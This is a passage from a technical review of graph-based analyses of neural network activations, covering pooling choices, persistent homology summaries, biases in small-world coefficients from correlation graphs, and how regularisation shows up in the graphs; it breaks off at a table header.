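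Corneanu and colleagues kept their graphs small by using one node per filter, and found 10,000 nodes to be a reasonable upper limit in practice. They call this definition robust because similar features, such as high correlations, appear even in a random subset of the filters, but they give no figures for this claim. This evidence is only about leaving out filters, so it does not show whether the maximum or the mean square would have produced a similar graph.

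Their experiments offer some indirect support for the spatial mean. One task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel, so location is essential to the output. Even in this task, summaries of graphs built from spatial means were related to the generalisation gap. The mean evidently kept some useful information, although another reduction might have kept more.

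Wu and colleagues tested their rule for stopping training on convolutional and fully connected layers separately, but they do not name the reduction function, so readers cannot tell whether the results depend on it. The two-channel example proves that a complete reversal is possible. It is still unknown how common such reversals are, or how large the effect is in trained networks, because none of the five papers in the table compares reduction functions on the same network.

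### Matching the rule to the network

One reasonable principle is to measure what the next layer receives, which was also the argument for recording activations after the nonlinearity. In some networks, this principle determines how to pool. He and Songdechakraiwut used ResNet-18, which averages each of the 512 maps from its last convolutional layer and passes the 512 means to the fully connected part. The rest of the network therefore uses only the spatial means of that convolutional layer.

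In the network of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, a pooling layer after the last convolutional layer leaves 128 maps of 4 × 4 positions, and the first fully connected layer receives all 2,048 values separately. That layer can weight a feature in the top left corner differently from the same feature in the bottom right, so a spatial mean discards positional differences that the network can use.

The correlation between two channels can also depend on whether the researcher records activations before or after a pooling layer. Suppose a layer that takes the maximum of each block follows channels A and C, and one block covers both positions. The pooled outputs of A and C are then (1, 2, 3) and (6, 5, 4). With the spatial mean, the correlation is +1 before pooling and −1 after it. With the spatial maximum, it is −1 both times, because pooling keeps the largest value in a map as long as the blocks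 cover the whole map.

A possible compromise is to average within parts of each map, such as its four quadrants. Using quadrants would give 1,792 nodes for the 448 channels, few enough for many kinds of graph analysis. The graph would then show whether two channels respond in the same quarter of the image, and small shifts within a quarter would have little effect.

### The parallel with brain regions

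Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they group voxels into regions, which is called parcellation. Averaging the voxels in a region at each moment is the same operation as averaging a channel over space for each image. The covariance of two regional averages is likewise the average of the covariances between all pairs of voxels with one from each region. If half the voxels in a region become more active while the other half become less active by the same amount, the regional average does not change and the region appears uninvolved.

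Every activation in a channel comes from applying the same filter to a different part of the image, so the activations share a function by design, and the architecture fixes which ones belong to the channel. By contrast, the researcher has to choose the boundary of a brain region, and the voxels inside it may have different functions.

A misplaced boundary between two brain regions can create an edge between them even when their signals are uncorrelated. Suppose regions X and Y are the same size, all the voxels within each region share one signal, and the two signals are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a researcher assigns a fifth of each region's voxels to the other, the two averages become 0.8X + 0.2Y and 0.2X + 0.8Y, and their correlation is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. This error can't occur when pooling by channel, because the network's architecture determines which channel each unit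 belongs to.

The size of a region matters as well. Suppose each voxel's activity is the sum of its region's signal, with a variance of 1, and independent noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the signals of two regions have a correlation of $\rho$ and each region contains $n$ voxels, the correlation of their averages is

$$r = \frac{\rho}{1 + \sigma^2/n}$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the correlation is 0.12 between single voxels, 0.43 between regions of 10 voxels, and 0.58 between regions of 100. Larger regions therefore have stronger edges even when the underlying signals are no more closely related, so a map with a few large regions tends to look more strongly connected than a map of the same brain with many small ones.

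Map size may have a similar effect in convolutional networks. In the network that Wu and colleagues used, a spatial mean covers 1,024 positions in the first layers but only 64 in the last. Local image detail acts like the noise in voxels, and more of it averages out in a larger map. The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes that the noise in different voxels is independent, whereas two channels that process the same image share much of this detail. Still, a difference in average edge strength between an early and a late layer could come partly from map size.

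## How is a dense correlation graph summarised?

Almost no correlation in a functional connectome is exactly zero, so every unit has an edge to every other and the graph is complete. Complete graphs of the same size have the same edges and differ only in their edge weights. Some researchers discard most of the edges and measure the graph that remains. Others keep every edge and record how the graph's shape changes as they vary the threshold for counting an edge.

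Four new units, A, B, C and D, are enough to show how each method works:

| Pair | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

### Keeping only the strongest edges

Zhang and colleagues used a standard procedure from brain research to turn the weighted graph into a binary one, in which each edge is either present or absent. They first chose a density, the share of all possible edges that the binary graph contains. A graph with $n$ units and $m$ edges has density $2m/(n(n-1))$.

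Keeping only the strongest edges could leave some units with no edges. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that joins all the units without a loop and has the largest total weight. The tree can be found by going through the edges from strongest to weakest and keeping an edge only if no path yet connects its two units. In the example, this keeps A–B and B–C, skips A–C because B already connects A and C, and keeps C–D. The tree has $n-1$ edges. Zhang and colleagues then added the strongest remaining edges until the graph reached the chosen density. At a density of 2.5%, a graph of 400 units has 1,995 edges, 399 of them from the tree.

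They described the binary graph with three measures. A unit's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them, and the graph's coefficient $C$ is the average over all units. The shortest path length between two units is the smallest number of edges that lead from one to the other, and $L$ is its average over all pairs. Global efficiency, $E$, averages the reciprocals of the path lengths, so short paths give a high value. If unit $i$ has $k_i$ neighbours with $t_i$ edges among them, and $l_{ij}$ is the shortest path length between units $i$ and $j$, then

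$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2t_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} l_{ij}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{l_{ij}}$$

A unit with only one neighbour usually gets a clustering coefficient of zero. The small-world coefficient, often used to describe brain networks, compares a graph's average clustering coefficient $C$ and average shortest path length $L$ with their values in random graphs.

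All three measures depend heavily on the density:

| Edges in the graph | Density | Clustering coefficient | Average path length | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree only | 50% | 0 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Tree and A–C | 67% | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Tree, A–C and B–D | 83% | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| All six | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the same correlations, the clustering coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 as the graph's density changes, so two networks are comparable only at equal density. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to choose a density. They argue that a high density includes noise and a low density removes important connections, so they compared training methods by calculating the measures at eight densities from 2.5% to 20%.

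Starting from the tree also affects the result. In the example, the three strongest edges form the triangle A–B–C, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.75 but leaves D isolated. The tree also has three edges, but it includes C–D (weight 0.4) instead of A–C (weight 0.7), so its clustering coefficient is 0. The effect is greatest at low densities, where the tree makes up a larger share of the edges. With 400 units, that share is 20% at a density of 2.5% and 2.5% at a density of 20%.

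Fixing the density also discards the overall strength of the correlations. If all six weights were a tenth as large, the binary graphs would be the same. A network whose units are almost uncorrelated still gets the full number of edges, many of which may come from random error.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology covers all thresholds, so the researcher does not have to choose one. Ballester and colleagues convert each correlation into a distance, $1-|r|$, so that strongly correlated units are close together. They then raise a threshold $t$ from zero and add an edge between two units once their distance is at most $t$. When three units are all connected to one another, the method also fills in the triangle between them. This growing structure is called a Vietoris–Rips filtration, which Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) describe in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network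 Analysis* as the most common choice for this kind of data.

At each threshold, the Betti number $\beta_0$ is the number of connected pieces, and $\beta_1$ is the number of independent loops that filled triangles do not cover. A persistence diagram plots each piece or loop as a point whose coordinates are the thresholds at which it appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). Zhang and colleagues instead plotted each Betti number against the threshold. They measured the difference between two networks by summing the squared gap between their curves over all thresholds.

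The four units start as four pieces, which merge at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. These values are 1 minus the weights in the maximum spanning tree. No loop lasts, because every new loop is a triangle and the method fills it immediately. A lasting loop needs at least four units. For example, if four units form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and opposite units 0.3, a loop appears at a distance of 0.4 and disappears at 0.7, when the edges across the ring fill it in.

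The measure $1-|r|$ is not a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose units P and Q are uncorrelated and equally variable, and unit S is their sum. S has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. The distance from P to Q is 1, but the route through S is only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. Ballester and colleagues give two reasons why the method still works. First, a Vietoris–Rips filtration does not need the triangle inequality, and small changes in the input still cause only small changes in the diagram. Second, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ satisfies the inequality and puts all pairs in the same order as $1-|r|$, so it produces the same sequence of structures as the threshold changes.

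The main drawback is the computing time. According to Ballester and colleagues, the basic algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the total number of units, edges and triangles. A network of 400 units has about 10.6 million possible triangles. Doubling the number of units multiplies the number of triangles by about eight, which could multiply the running time by about 500. Finding only the connected pieces takes much less time because it requires just the spanning tree.

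Two persistence diagrams can be compared using the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching between their points that requires the least total movement. A point without a partner moves to the diagonal, where birth equals death.

### Persistent graph homology

Songdechakraiwut and Chung (2020), in *Topological Learning for Brain Networks*, simplified this procedure for brain networks. Songdechakraiwut and Wu later applied the simplified method, persistent graph homology, to artificial ones. It leaves triangles unfilled, so a triangle counts as a loop. It also works in the opposite direction, starting with the complete graph and removing edges from weakest to strongest:

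| Edge removed | Weight | Effect | Pieces afterwards | Independent loops afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| A–D | 0.2 | Destroys a loop | 1 | 2 |
| B–D | 0.3 | Destroys a loop | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 0.4 | Splits off D | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.7 | Destroys a loop | 2 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.8 | Splits off C | 3 | 0 |
| A–B | 0.9 | Separates A and B | 4 | 0 |

Each removal either splits a piece in two or destroys a loop, never both. When an edge is removed, only stronger edges remain. If those edges still connect its two units, the edge was part of a loop, and removing it destroys that loop. Otherwise, the removal splits the piece. The edges that split a piece are exactly the edges of the maximum spanning tree, because an edge belongs to the tree only if no path of stronger edges connects its units.

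Every split gives birth to a new piece, and pieces never disappear afterwards. All loops exist from the start, so only their deaths matter. The example therefore has births at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and deaths at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. In general, $M$ units have $M(M-1)/2$ edges, and $M-1$ of them belong to the tree:

$$\text{births: } M-1, \qquad \text{deaths: } \frac{M(M-1)}{2}-(M-1) = \frac{(M-1)(M-2)}{2}$$

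Each piece or loop is now a single number rather than a point in a plane, which makes the Wasserstein distance easy to calculate. For two networks of equal size, one sorts the births of each network from smallest to largest and compares them position by position, then does the same for the deaths. If $b_l$ and $d_l$ are the $l$-th smallest birth and death in one network, and $b'_l$ and $d'_l$ are those in the other, the combined distance is

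$$W = \sqrt{\sum_{l}(b_l-b'_l)^2+\sum_{l}(d_l-d'_l)^2}$$

Songdechakraiwut, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Topological Clustering with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that when births are matched with births and deaths with deaths, matching them in sorted order minimises the sum of squared differences. For example, matching the lists (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.8) in order gives a sum of 0.02, whereas the crossed matching gives 0.52.

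Songdechakraiwut and Wu timed persistent graph homology against five conventional methods on an Apple M1 Pro processor. The conventional methods could handle dense graphs of only a few hundred units. Persistent graph homology calculated the exact distance between graphs with thousands of units and millions of edges in about one second. Its advantage is much smaller for small networks. When Wu and colleagues monitored 400 units during training, an epoch averaged 1.22 seconds with persistent graph homology and 1.42 seconds with the ordinary Wasserstein distance between persistence diagrams.

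The faster method also loses some information. In the ring of four units, four edges have weight 0.6 and two have weight 0.3. The same weights can be rearranged to form a triangle of strong edges with the fourth unit attached to one corner. Both graphs have births at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 and deaths at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so persistent graph homology cannot distinguish them. Ordinary persistent homology can, because only the ring has a lasting loop.

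### Different graphs with the same summary

Swapping the weights of C–D and B–D in the original example gives C–D a weight of 0.3 and B–D a weight of 0.4. The maximum spanning tree then contains A–B, B–C and B–D. The births are still 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and the deaths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so the distance between the two graphs is zero.

Relabelling the units cannot turn one graph into the other. The original tree is a chain from A through B and C to D, and the swap turns it into a star with B at the centre. The tree's average path length falls from 1.67 to 1.5, so the binary graph measures can detect a difference that the sorted lists cannot.

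Ignoring which units an edge joins is also the main strength of persistent graph homology, because it lets researchers compare networks without first matching their units. If two networks start from different random weights, unit 17 in one has no particular relationship to unit 17 in the other, so comparing their correlation matrices entry by entry would mean little without such matching.

Brain researchers often know which nodes correspond across networks, and this information can be useful. Songdechakraiwut and colleagues studied electrical recordings from eleven neurosurgical patients who received increasing doses of an anaesthetic. They grouped the resulting networks using a weighted combination of the topological distance and an edge-by-edge comparison. The groups matched the patients' states of arousal best when the topological part had a weight between 0.4 and 0.7, so the location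 of the connections provided information that was not in the topology alone.

Some analyses of artificial networks also have a known correspondence between units. Wu and colleagues compared the same network after successive epochs, so unit 17 was the same unit each time. An edge-by-edge comparison could have detected changes like the swap of C–D and B–D. Illeperuma and colleagues used a summary that keeps track of individual units. They calculated one coordinate per unit from the similarity matrix of the output layer, so that units with similar patterns of connections receive similar values.

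### The histogram as a baseline

Together, the births and deaths contain every edge weight exactly once. Merging the two lists gives the sorted list of all correlations, which contains the same information as a fine-grained histogram. Persistent graph homology adds only the division of the edges into tree edges and other edges.

Dividing the edges into births and deaths can distinguish graphs that have identical edge-weight histograms. Suppose four units have three edges of 0.6 and three of 0.1. If the strong edges form a triangle, the births are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 and the deaths are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. If the strong edges form a chain, all the births are 0.6 and all the deaths are 0.1. The topological distance between the two graphs is 0.71.

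In larger networks, however, the tree contains a much smaller share of the edges. It has half of them with 4 units but only 0.5% with 400, where there are 399 births and 79,401 deaths. With 400 units, the births would have to differ by about 14 times as much per edge as the deaths to contribute equally to the combined distance. The distance therefore depends mostly on the deaths, which are all the correlations except the 399 in the tree. Wu and colleagues dropped the births and compared only the deaths.

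Simulations by Songdechakraiwut and Chung also suggest that the deaths contain most of the information. They generated pairs of groups of 100-node networks, with the two groups differing in their number of modules (sets of strongly connected nodes). When one group had 2 modules, the other had 10 and there was little noise, a test based on births missed the difference in 70% of simulations, whereas a test based on deaths missed it in 2%. Songdechakraiwut and Chung attribute this to the much larger number of loops. For networks of different sizes, they compare the distributions of the births and of the deaths instead of matching individual values, which makes the similarity to a histogram comparison explicit.

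*Fast Topological Clustering with Wasserstein Distance* tests whether dividing the edge weights into births and deaths helps to distinguish networks. Songdechakraiwut and colleagues simulated networks of 60 nodes with two, three or five modules and tried to group them by number of modules. Sorting all the edge weights without dividing them worked almost exactly as well as the topological method. They concluded that the division made no apparent difference in these dense networks, but expected it to matter in sparse ones.

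The simulation's design helps explain this result. With the clearest modules, about 49% of the edges in a two-module network come from the distribution of strong weights, compared with 25% in a five-module network. Their edge-weight histograms therefore differ regardless of topology. The 2026 review *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* describes a related idea from brain research, in which researchers calculate the expected births and deaths from an assumed distribution of edge weights.

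A study that uses persistent graph homology should therefore also report how well a histogram of the correlations performs. If the histogram separates two kinds of network equally well, the result may show only that one kind has stronger correlations overall, not that its connections are arranged differently. The histogram also takes less computation, since it does not require a spanning tree. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compared their method with six others, none of which was a histogram. Only one of the six used the edge weights directly, and it compared them entry by entry, which puts it at a disadvantage when the units of separately trained networks do not correspond. Wu and colleagues did not test a histogram either.

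## Are these graphs small-world networks like the brain's?

A small-world network combines high clustering with short paths. The small-world coefficient compares a graph's clustering coefficient $C$ and average path length $L$ with those of a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges:

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}$$

By convention, a graph with a small-world coefficient above 1 counts as small-world. If every pair of nodes in the random graph is equally likely to have an edge, its expected clustering coefficient equals its density, so $C_{\text{rand}}$ is about 0.025 at a density of 2.5%. A graph with a clustering coefficient of 0.15, six times the random graph's, and paths 1.5 times as long would have a small-world coefficient of 6/1.5 = 4.

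The density also limits the coefficient. Clustering cannot exceed 1, so the coefficient cannot exceed about 40 at a density of 2.5%, or 5 at 20%, unless the paths are shorter than in the random graph. Coefficients from studies that used different densities are therefore not comparable.

Neuroscientists valued the small-world property because it seemed to reconcile specialisation with fast communication. Groups of brain regions could specialise within tight clusters and exchange information quickly over short paths. *Beware of the small world neuroscientist* describes this proposed benefit and the property's association with fast, reliable communication. The property also drew clinical interest because some studies found weaker small-world organisation in people with Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia.

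Zhang and colleagues tested whether artificial networks are small-world networks too. For each of three image datasets, they trained fully connected networks of four designs, with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 500 units. They trained each design ten times from different random weights, for a total of 120 networks, and built each graph at a density of 2.5%. The small-world coefficients were between 3.0 and 5.0 for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and between 1.6 and 2.6 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They did not depend in any simple way on a network's width or depth.

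Zhang and colleagues concluded that artificial networks have a "brain-like functional organization" that helps them transmit and process information. The result is consistent across 120 networks, but all of them were trained, and their graphs were compared with random graphs. Random graphs are not built from correlations, which can produce clustering on their own.

### Why correlations produce triangles

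If unit A correlates strongly with B, and B with C, then A and C must also correlate. To see why, subtract the mean from each activation profile and treat the result as an arrow in a space with one dimension per image. The correlation of two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between A and C cannot be larger than the angle from A to B plus the angle from B to C, which gives

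$$r_{AC} \;\geq\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If two of the three correlations among three units are 0.9, each corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and the third correlation is at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. The same bound holds for absolute correlations, because reversing the sign of a unit's activations does not change them.

The guarantee disappears for weaker correlations. If two correlations are 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02. But if A and C are uncorrelated after accounting for B, their correlation is the product of the other two, 0.49. *Clustering Coefficients for Correlation Networks* (Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2018) treats this product as the correlation to expect by default. So when a researcher keeps only the strongest correlations as edges, two neighbours of the same unit are more likely to be connected than other pairs are.

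Correlation graphs can be more clustered than random graphs even when the units are unrelated. In a rough calculation for units with independent, normally distributed activations, keeping the strongest 2.5% of absolute correlations gives about 1.1 times the clustering of a random graph with 1,000 images. The ratio rises to about 2.5 with 64 images and about nine with ten.

A large probe set removes this chance effect, but a similar one can remain in a classifier. If every unit responded identically to all images of the same class, its profile on a ten-class dataset would contain only ten distinct values, so ten thousand images would have the same effect as ten. With random class preferences and classes of equal size, clustering would again be about nine times that of a random graph. Real units' responses also vary within classes, so the effect should be smaller, but coefficients of 3 to 5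 do not require any elaborate organisation.

Training may not be necessary either. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Units with random weights respond largely to those directions.

### The same problem in brain research

Neuroscientists had identified this bias a decade before the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) showed that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random graphs, and partial correlation networks less clustered. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, they found small-world properties even in networks built from independent processes, and correlations between neighbours that were well above the theoretical minimum.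 To account for this without abandoning correlation, they proposed comparing each network with null networks, which are artificial networks that have the clustering correlation itself produces. This gave more conservative estimates of small-world organisation.

Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, started from wiring that they knew to be random. In one example, they simulated 100 nodes, linked each pair with a probability of 10%, and recorded 300 time points. At each step, a node's activity depended on its own previous activity, that of its neighbours, and random noise. They then correlated the nodes and kept as many edges as the wiring had:

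| | Random wiring | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| Average path length | 2.16 | 2.31 |

The correlation graph was small-world, although the system that produced it was not. Its clustering was 2.18 times that of the wiring and its paths were 1.07 times as long, which gives a small-world coefficient of 2.04.

Longer recordings would not have solved the problem. In a larger set of simulations, Hlinka and colleagues calculated the exact correlations that an infinitely long recording would give, and the coefficient was still above 1 for nearly all settings. It generally rose as the density of the correlation graph fell, reaching the hundreds in some cases. *Making Large-Scale Networks from fMRI Data* reports that, in simulations of four kinds of network, pairwise correlation inflated the coefficient whether or not the true network was small-world.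 The inflation appeared to grow with the number of observations.

The 2012 simulations did not show how much of the effect in real brains came from this bias. The same group addressed that question in a 2017 paper. *Small-world property of functional connectivity revisited*, a poster on this work by Hlinka, Hartman and colleagues, describes ten-minute resting fMRI scans of 84 healthy volunteers. The researchers divided each brain into 90 regions and built graphs at a density of 20%. They then fitted a linear model that predicts each region's activity from the previous activity of all regions, and randomly scrambled the model's connections.

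| Source of the time series | Mean small-world coefficient |
|---|---|
| Brain scans | 2.33 |
| Fitted model | 2.32 |
| Fitted model with scrambled connections | 2.18 |

The scrambled model reproduced 89% of the brain's excess over 1, and the remaining difference was statistically significant but small. The blog post *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* (2018) quotes the 2017 paper's conclusion that the bias explains "most, if not all, of the observed effect in the brain data", and criticizes network neuroscientists for not having acknowledged the finding.

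These figures do not apply directly to artificial networks. The poster's results held for a second division of the brain, into 200 regions, but not fully for absolute correlation, which Zhang and colleagues used. However, the 2012 paper suggests that the bias should also affect data that are not time series, because the bias comes from the correlation matrix itself.

A study of brain anatomy gives some evidence that the bias does not fully account for small-world results. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, correlated the grey-matter volumes of 90 brain regions across 31 healthy young people, and did the same for 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia. Each region had one value per person, much as an artificial unit has one activation per image. Both groups' networks were small-world when compared with each of three kinds of null network.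 However, the choice of null changed the size of the coefficient and, at higher densities, which group had the larger values. Hosseini and Kesler concluded that none of the three was perfect.

### Which controls would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues describe their comparison graph only as an "equivalent random network". Such a graph is commonly made by swapping edges at random while keeping each node's number of neighbours. This preserves hubs but destroys the triangles that correlation produces. In the 2012 simulations, comparing against such graphs reduced the bias but did not remove it.

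Three other controls would be more informative:

| Control | What it preserves | What a similar coefficient would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks of the same design | The architecture and the images | Training is not the cause |
| Trained networks with the weights shuffled within each layer | Also the distribution of the trained weights | The learned arrangement of the weights is not the cause |
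| Graphs from random covariance matrices whose entries have a similar distribution to the real ones | The overall pattern of weak and strong relationships, and the triangles that correlation produces | The specific groups of related units are not the cause |

The random covariance matrices are the null model that Zalesky and colleagues proposed and Hosseini and Kesler tested. Shuffling the weights would be the closest equivalent of scrambling the connections in the fitted brain model. All the graphs should have the same density and come from the same images. If trained networks scored clearly higher than all three controls, training would have added some structure, but sorting images into ten classes might be enough to explain that structure.

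Zhang and colleagues used none of these controls, and no later study appears to have applied them to the small-world coefficient of an artificial network. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) tracked the correlation graphs of fully connected MNIST networks, starting before training. The graphs were weakly organised at first. Many units became correlated within about 100 training steps, and in smaller networks the graph then shrank again. But Liu and Wang kept the correlation threshold fixed, so networks with weak correlations had few edges. If the graphs were compared at a fixed density instead, an untrained network could be just as clustered as a trained one.

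The most extensive recent evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who calculated a similar index for graphs of attention heads in language models, using global efficiency instead of path length. Their graphs had a density of 25%, and the random graphs used for comparison preserved each head's number of neighbours. Across six models, the index ranged from 0.92 to 1.82, and models with a higher index predicted the answers to reasoning questions better. However, the index also rose with model size, which ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, so it may simply reflect size.

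Huang and colleagues also examined one model, Pythia-6.9B, at seven stages of training, so model size was constant. The index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on easier questions and from 0.46 to 1.19 on harder ones, while the model's predictions improved. It exceeded 1 only at the last stage. This is better evidence that training changes the graph, but any quantity that rises steadily during training would show the same association with performance. The comparison again lacks an untrained model, since the first stage came after 4,000 training steps, and it again lacks a null model that preserves the effects of correlation.

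The values below 1 show that a correlation-based graph does not always count as small-world. The index depends on the similarity measure and on the random graphs used for comparison. Huang and colleagues used a measure that adds up several correlations for each pair of heads. Heads with more varied activity can score highly with many others and become hubs, and random graphs that preserve these hubs can also be highly clustered.

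Masuda and colleagues offer a way to measure clustering without a threshold or a random graph. For two neighbours B and C of unit A, they calculate the partial correlation that remains after accounting for A:

$$r_{BC|A} = \frac{r_{BC}-r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}$$

If unit A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, the partial correlation between B and C controlling for A is zero when their correlation is 0.81 and 0.47 when it is 0.9. The clustering coefficient of A is the average absolute partial correlation over all such pairs, with more weight for pairs that correlate strongly with A. The calculation uses only three units at a time, so it doesn't require inverting the full correlation matrix. Researchers could apply it to artificial networks without changing how they record activations.

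### A short path is not a route for information

Even a small-world coefficient that passed every control would not show that a network transmits information efficiently. Two units in the same layer of a feedforward network can share a strong correlation edge even though neither sends a signal to the other. If the graph contains the path A–B–C and all three units are in the same layer, setting B's activation to zero would not change A or C.

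A path can even join units that share no information. In the earlier example, unit S is the sum of P and Q and has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so a graph with a threshold of 0.5 contains the path P–S–Q even if P and Q are independent. Liu and Wang suggest that highly connected units create very short paths that speed up communication, but the edges in their graphs are also correlations, so the same objection applies.

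Fully connected networks of the same design have the same routes from input to output, before and after training, so a signal takes the same number of steps whatever the correlation graph looks like. Training can change how much of the signal each weight passes on, but path length in a correlation graph does not measure this.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the networks transmit information using few resources. In a brain, long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so sparse wiring can save both. But the graph's density of 2.5% doesn't show how much computation the artificial network needs, because Zhang and colleagues chose that density and the network performs the same multiplications whichever correlations the graph includes.

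## What do the graphs show about regularisation and input classes?

Regularisation is any change to training that helps a network perform well on new data instead of fitting accidents of its training examples. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's weighted total so that it has a standard mean and variance across each small batch of training examples. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at every training step, but the finished network uses all of them. L2 regularisation discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of all the squared weights to the error that training minimises. All three change the weights a network learns, so they may also change how its units correlate.

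### What Zhang and colleagues measured and what they borrowed

Zhang and colleagues compared batch normalisation, dropout at a rate of 50%, and no regularisation. They used eight designs of fully connected network across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each design and method they trained 20 networks from different random weights, which makes 480 networks in total. Networks within a group had similar graphs. Compared with no regularisation, the two methods had opposite effects:

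| Property of the graph | Batch normalisation | Dropout | How Zhang and colleagues interpret a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global efficiency | Higher | Lower | Fast, integrated communication |
| Average path length | Lower | Higher | Slower communication |
| Clustering coefficient | Lower | Higher | Fault tolerance and specialisation |
| Connected pieces at the same threshold | More | Fewer | Few, weak groups of similar units |
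| Largest number of loops at any threshold | Higher | Lower | Possibly a better ability to encode features |

Zhang and colleagues measured the directions of change, but their interpretations of efficiency, path length and clustering come from brain research, and their interpretation of loops draws on earlier machine learning papers. They did not delete units to test fault tolerance, alter images to test robustness, or check what any group of units responds to. The finding that dropout makes networks more robust and batch normalisation makes them less robust comes from earlier studies, and they used the graphs to explain it.

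One step in that explanation is weak. Zhang and colleagues argue that lower clustering should make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because a highly clustered network withstands random ones. But a random attack on a graph removes nodes, whereas an adversarial attack changes only the input, so a network could withstand the first and still be vulnerable to the second.

The results for efficiency and clustering are also closely related. Graphs of equal density have the same number of edges, so if more edges lie within tight groups, fewer connect the groups, and paths tend to become longer. Zhang and colleagues used the opposite effects of the two methods to explain why networks can perform worse when trained with both, but they did not train any networks that way.

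They also tested whether the graphs reveal the training method. For four of the designs, they grouped the networks by the similarity of their Betti curves, which count the connected pieces or loops at each threshold. The groups matched the training methods, whereas groups based on test accuracy did not. Test accuracy is a weak comparison, though, because it gives only one number per network. The curve for connected pieces worked best. At any threshold, the number of pieces is one more than the number of maximum spanning tree edges that fall below it, so this curve records only the strengths of the tree edges.

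### Recovering the training method

Songdechakraiwut and Wu tested this more systematically and added L2 regularisation. For each of the same three datasets, they trained 80 networks, 20 with each of the three methods and 20 with none. They then computed one connectome per network from held-out images. Average test accuracy was 98% on MNIST, 89% on Fashion-MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10, whichever method they used.

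They sorted the 80 connectomes into four clusters without using the labels for training method. The algorithm starts from random clusters, averages the sorted births and deaths within each one, moves every network to the cluster with the nearest average, and repeats. They scored the result by purity, which is the share of all networks whose training method is the most common one in their cluster, and averaged the score over 20 random starts.

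They also clustered the networks with five methods based on ordinary persistent homology, and with an entry-by-entry comparison of the correlation matrices. Each cell gives the purity for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, in that order:

| Networks in the comparison | Songdechakraiwut and Wu's method | Best of the five topological rivals | Entry-by-entry comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.78, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.78, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.51 |
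| Batch normalisation and none | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.56 |
| Dropout and none | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.62 |
| L2 and none | 0.80, 1.00, 0.94 | 0.70, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 |

The graphs clearly carry information about the training method, but the results do not show that persistent graph homology extracts it best. It did better than the strongest competing method in five of the twelve comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three. With all four groups, competing methods did better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though persistent graph homology has a clearer advantage in speed.

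With all four groups, its purity also had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12 across random starts, although the networks were the same each time. Four of the five topological methods it was compared with used a different clustering algorithm, k-medoids, and their scores varied by at most 0.04. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the clustering algorithm rather than from the way each method summarises a graph.

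L2 regularisation was the hardest to detect on MNIST. This is plausible because L2 regularisation mainly limits the size of the weights, and Pearson correlation ignores the scale of a unit's activations.

### One graph per class

In their second study, Songdechakraiwut and Wu asked whether the same network has different connectomes for different kinds of image. They divided the held-out images by class, such as the digit 3 or a type of clothing, and computed each network's connectome separately for each class. Twenty networks and ten classes gave 200 graphs per training method, which they sorted into ten clusters.

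| Dataset | Songdechakraiwut and Wu's method | Best of the five topological rivals | Entry-by-entry comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
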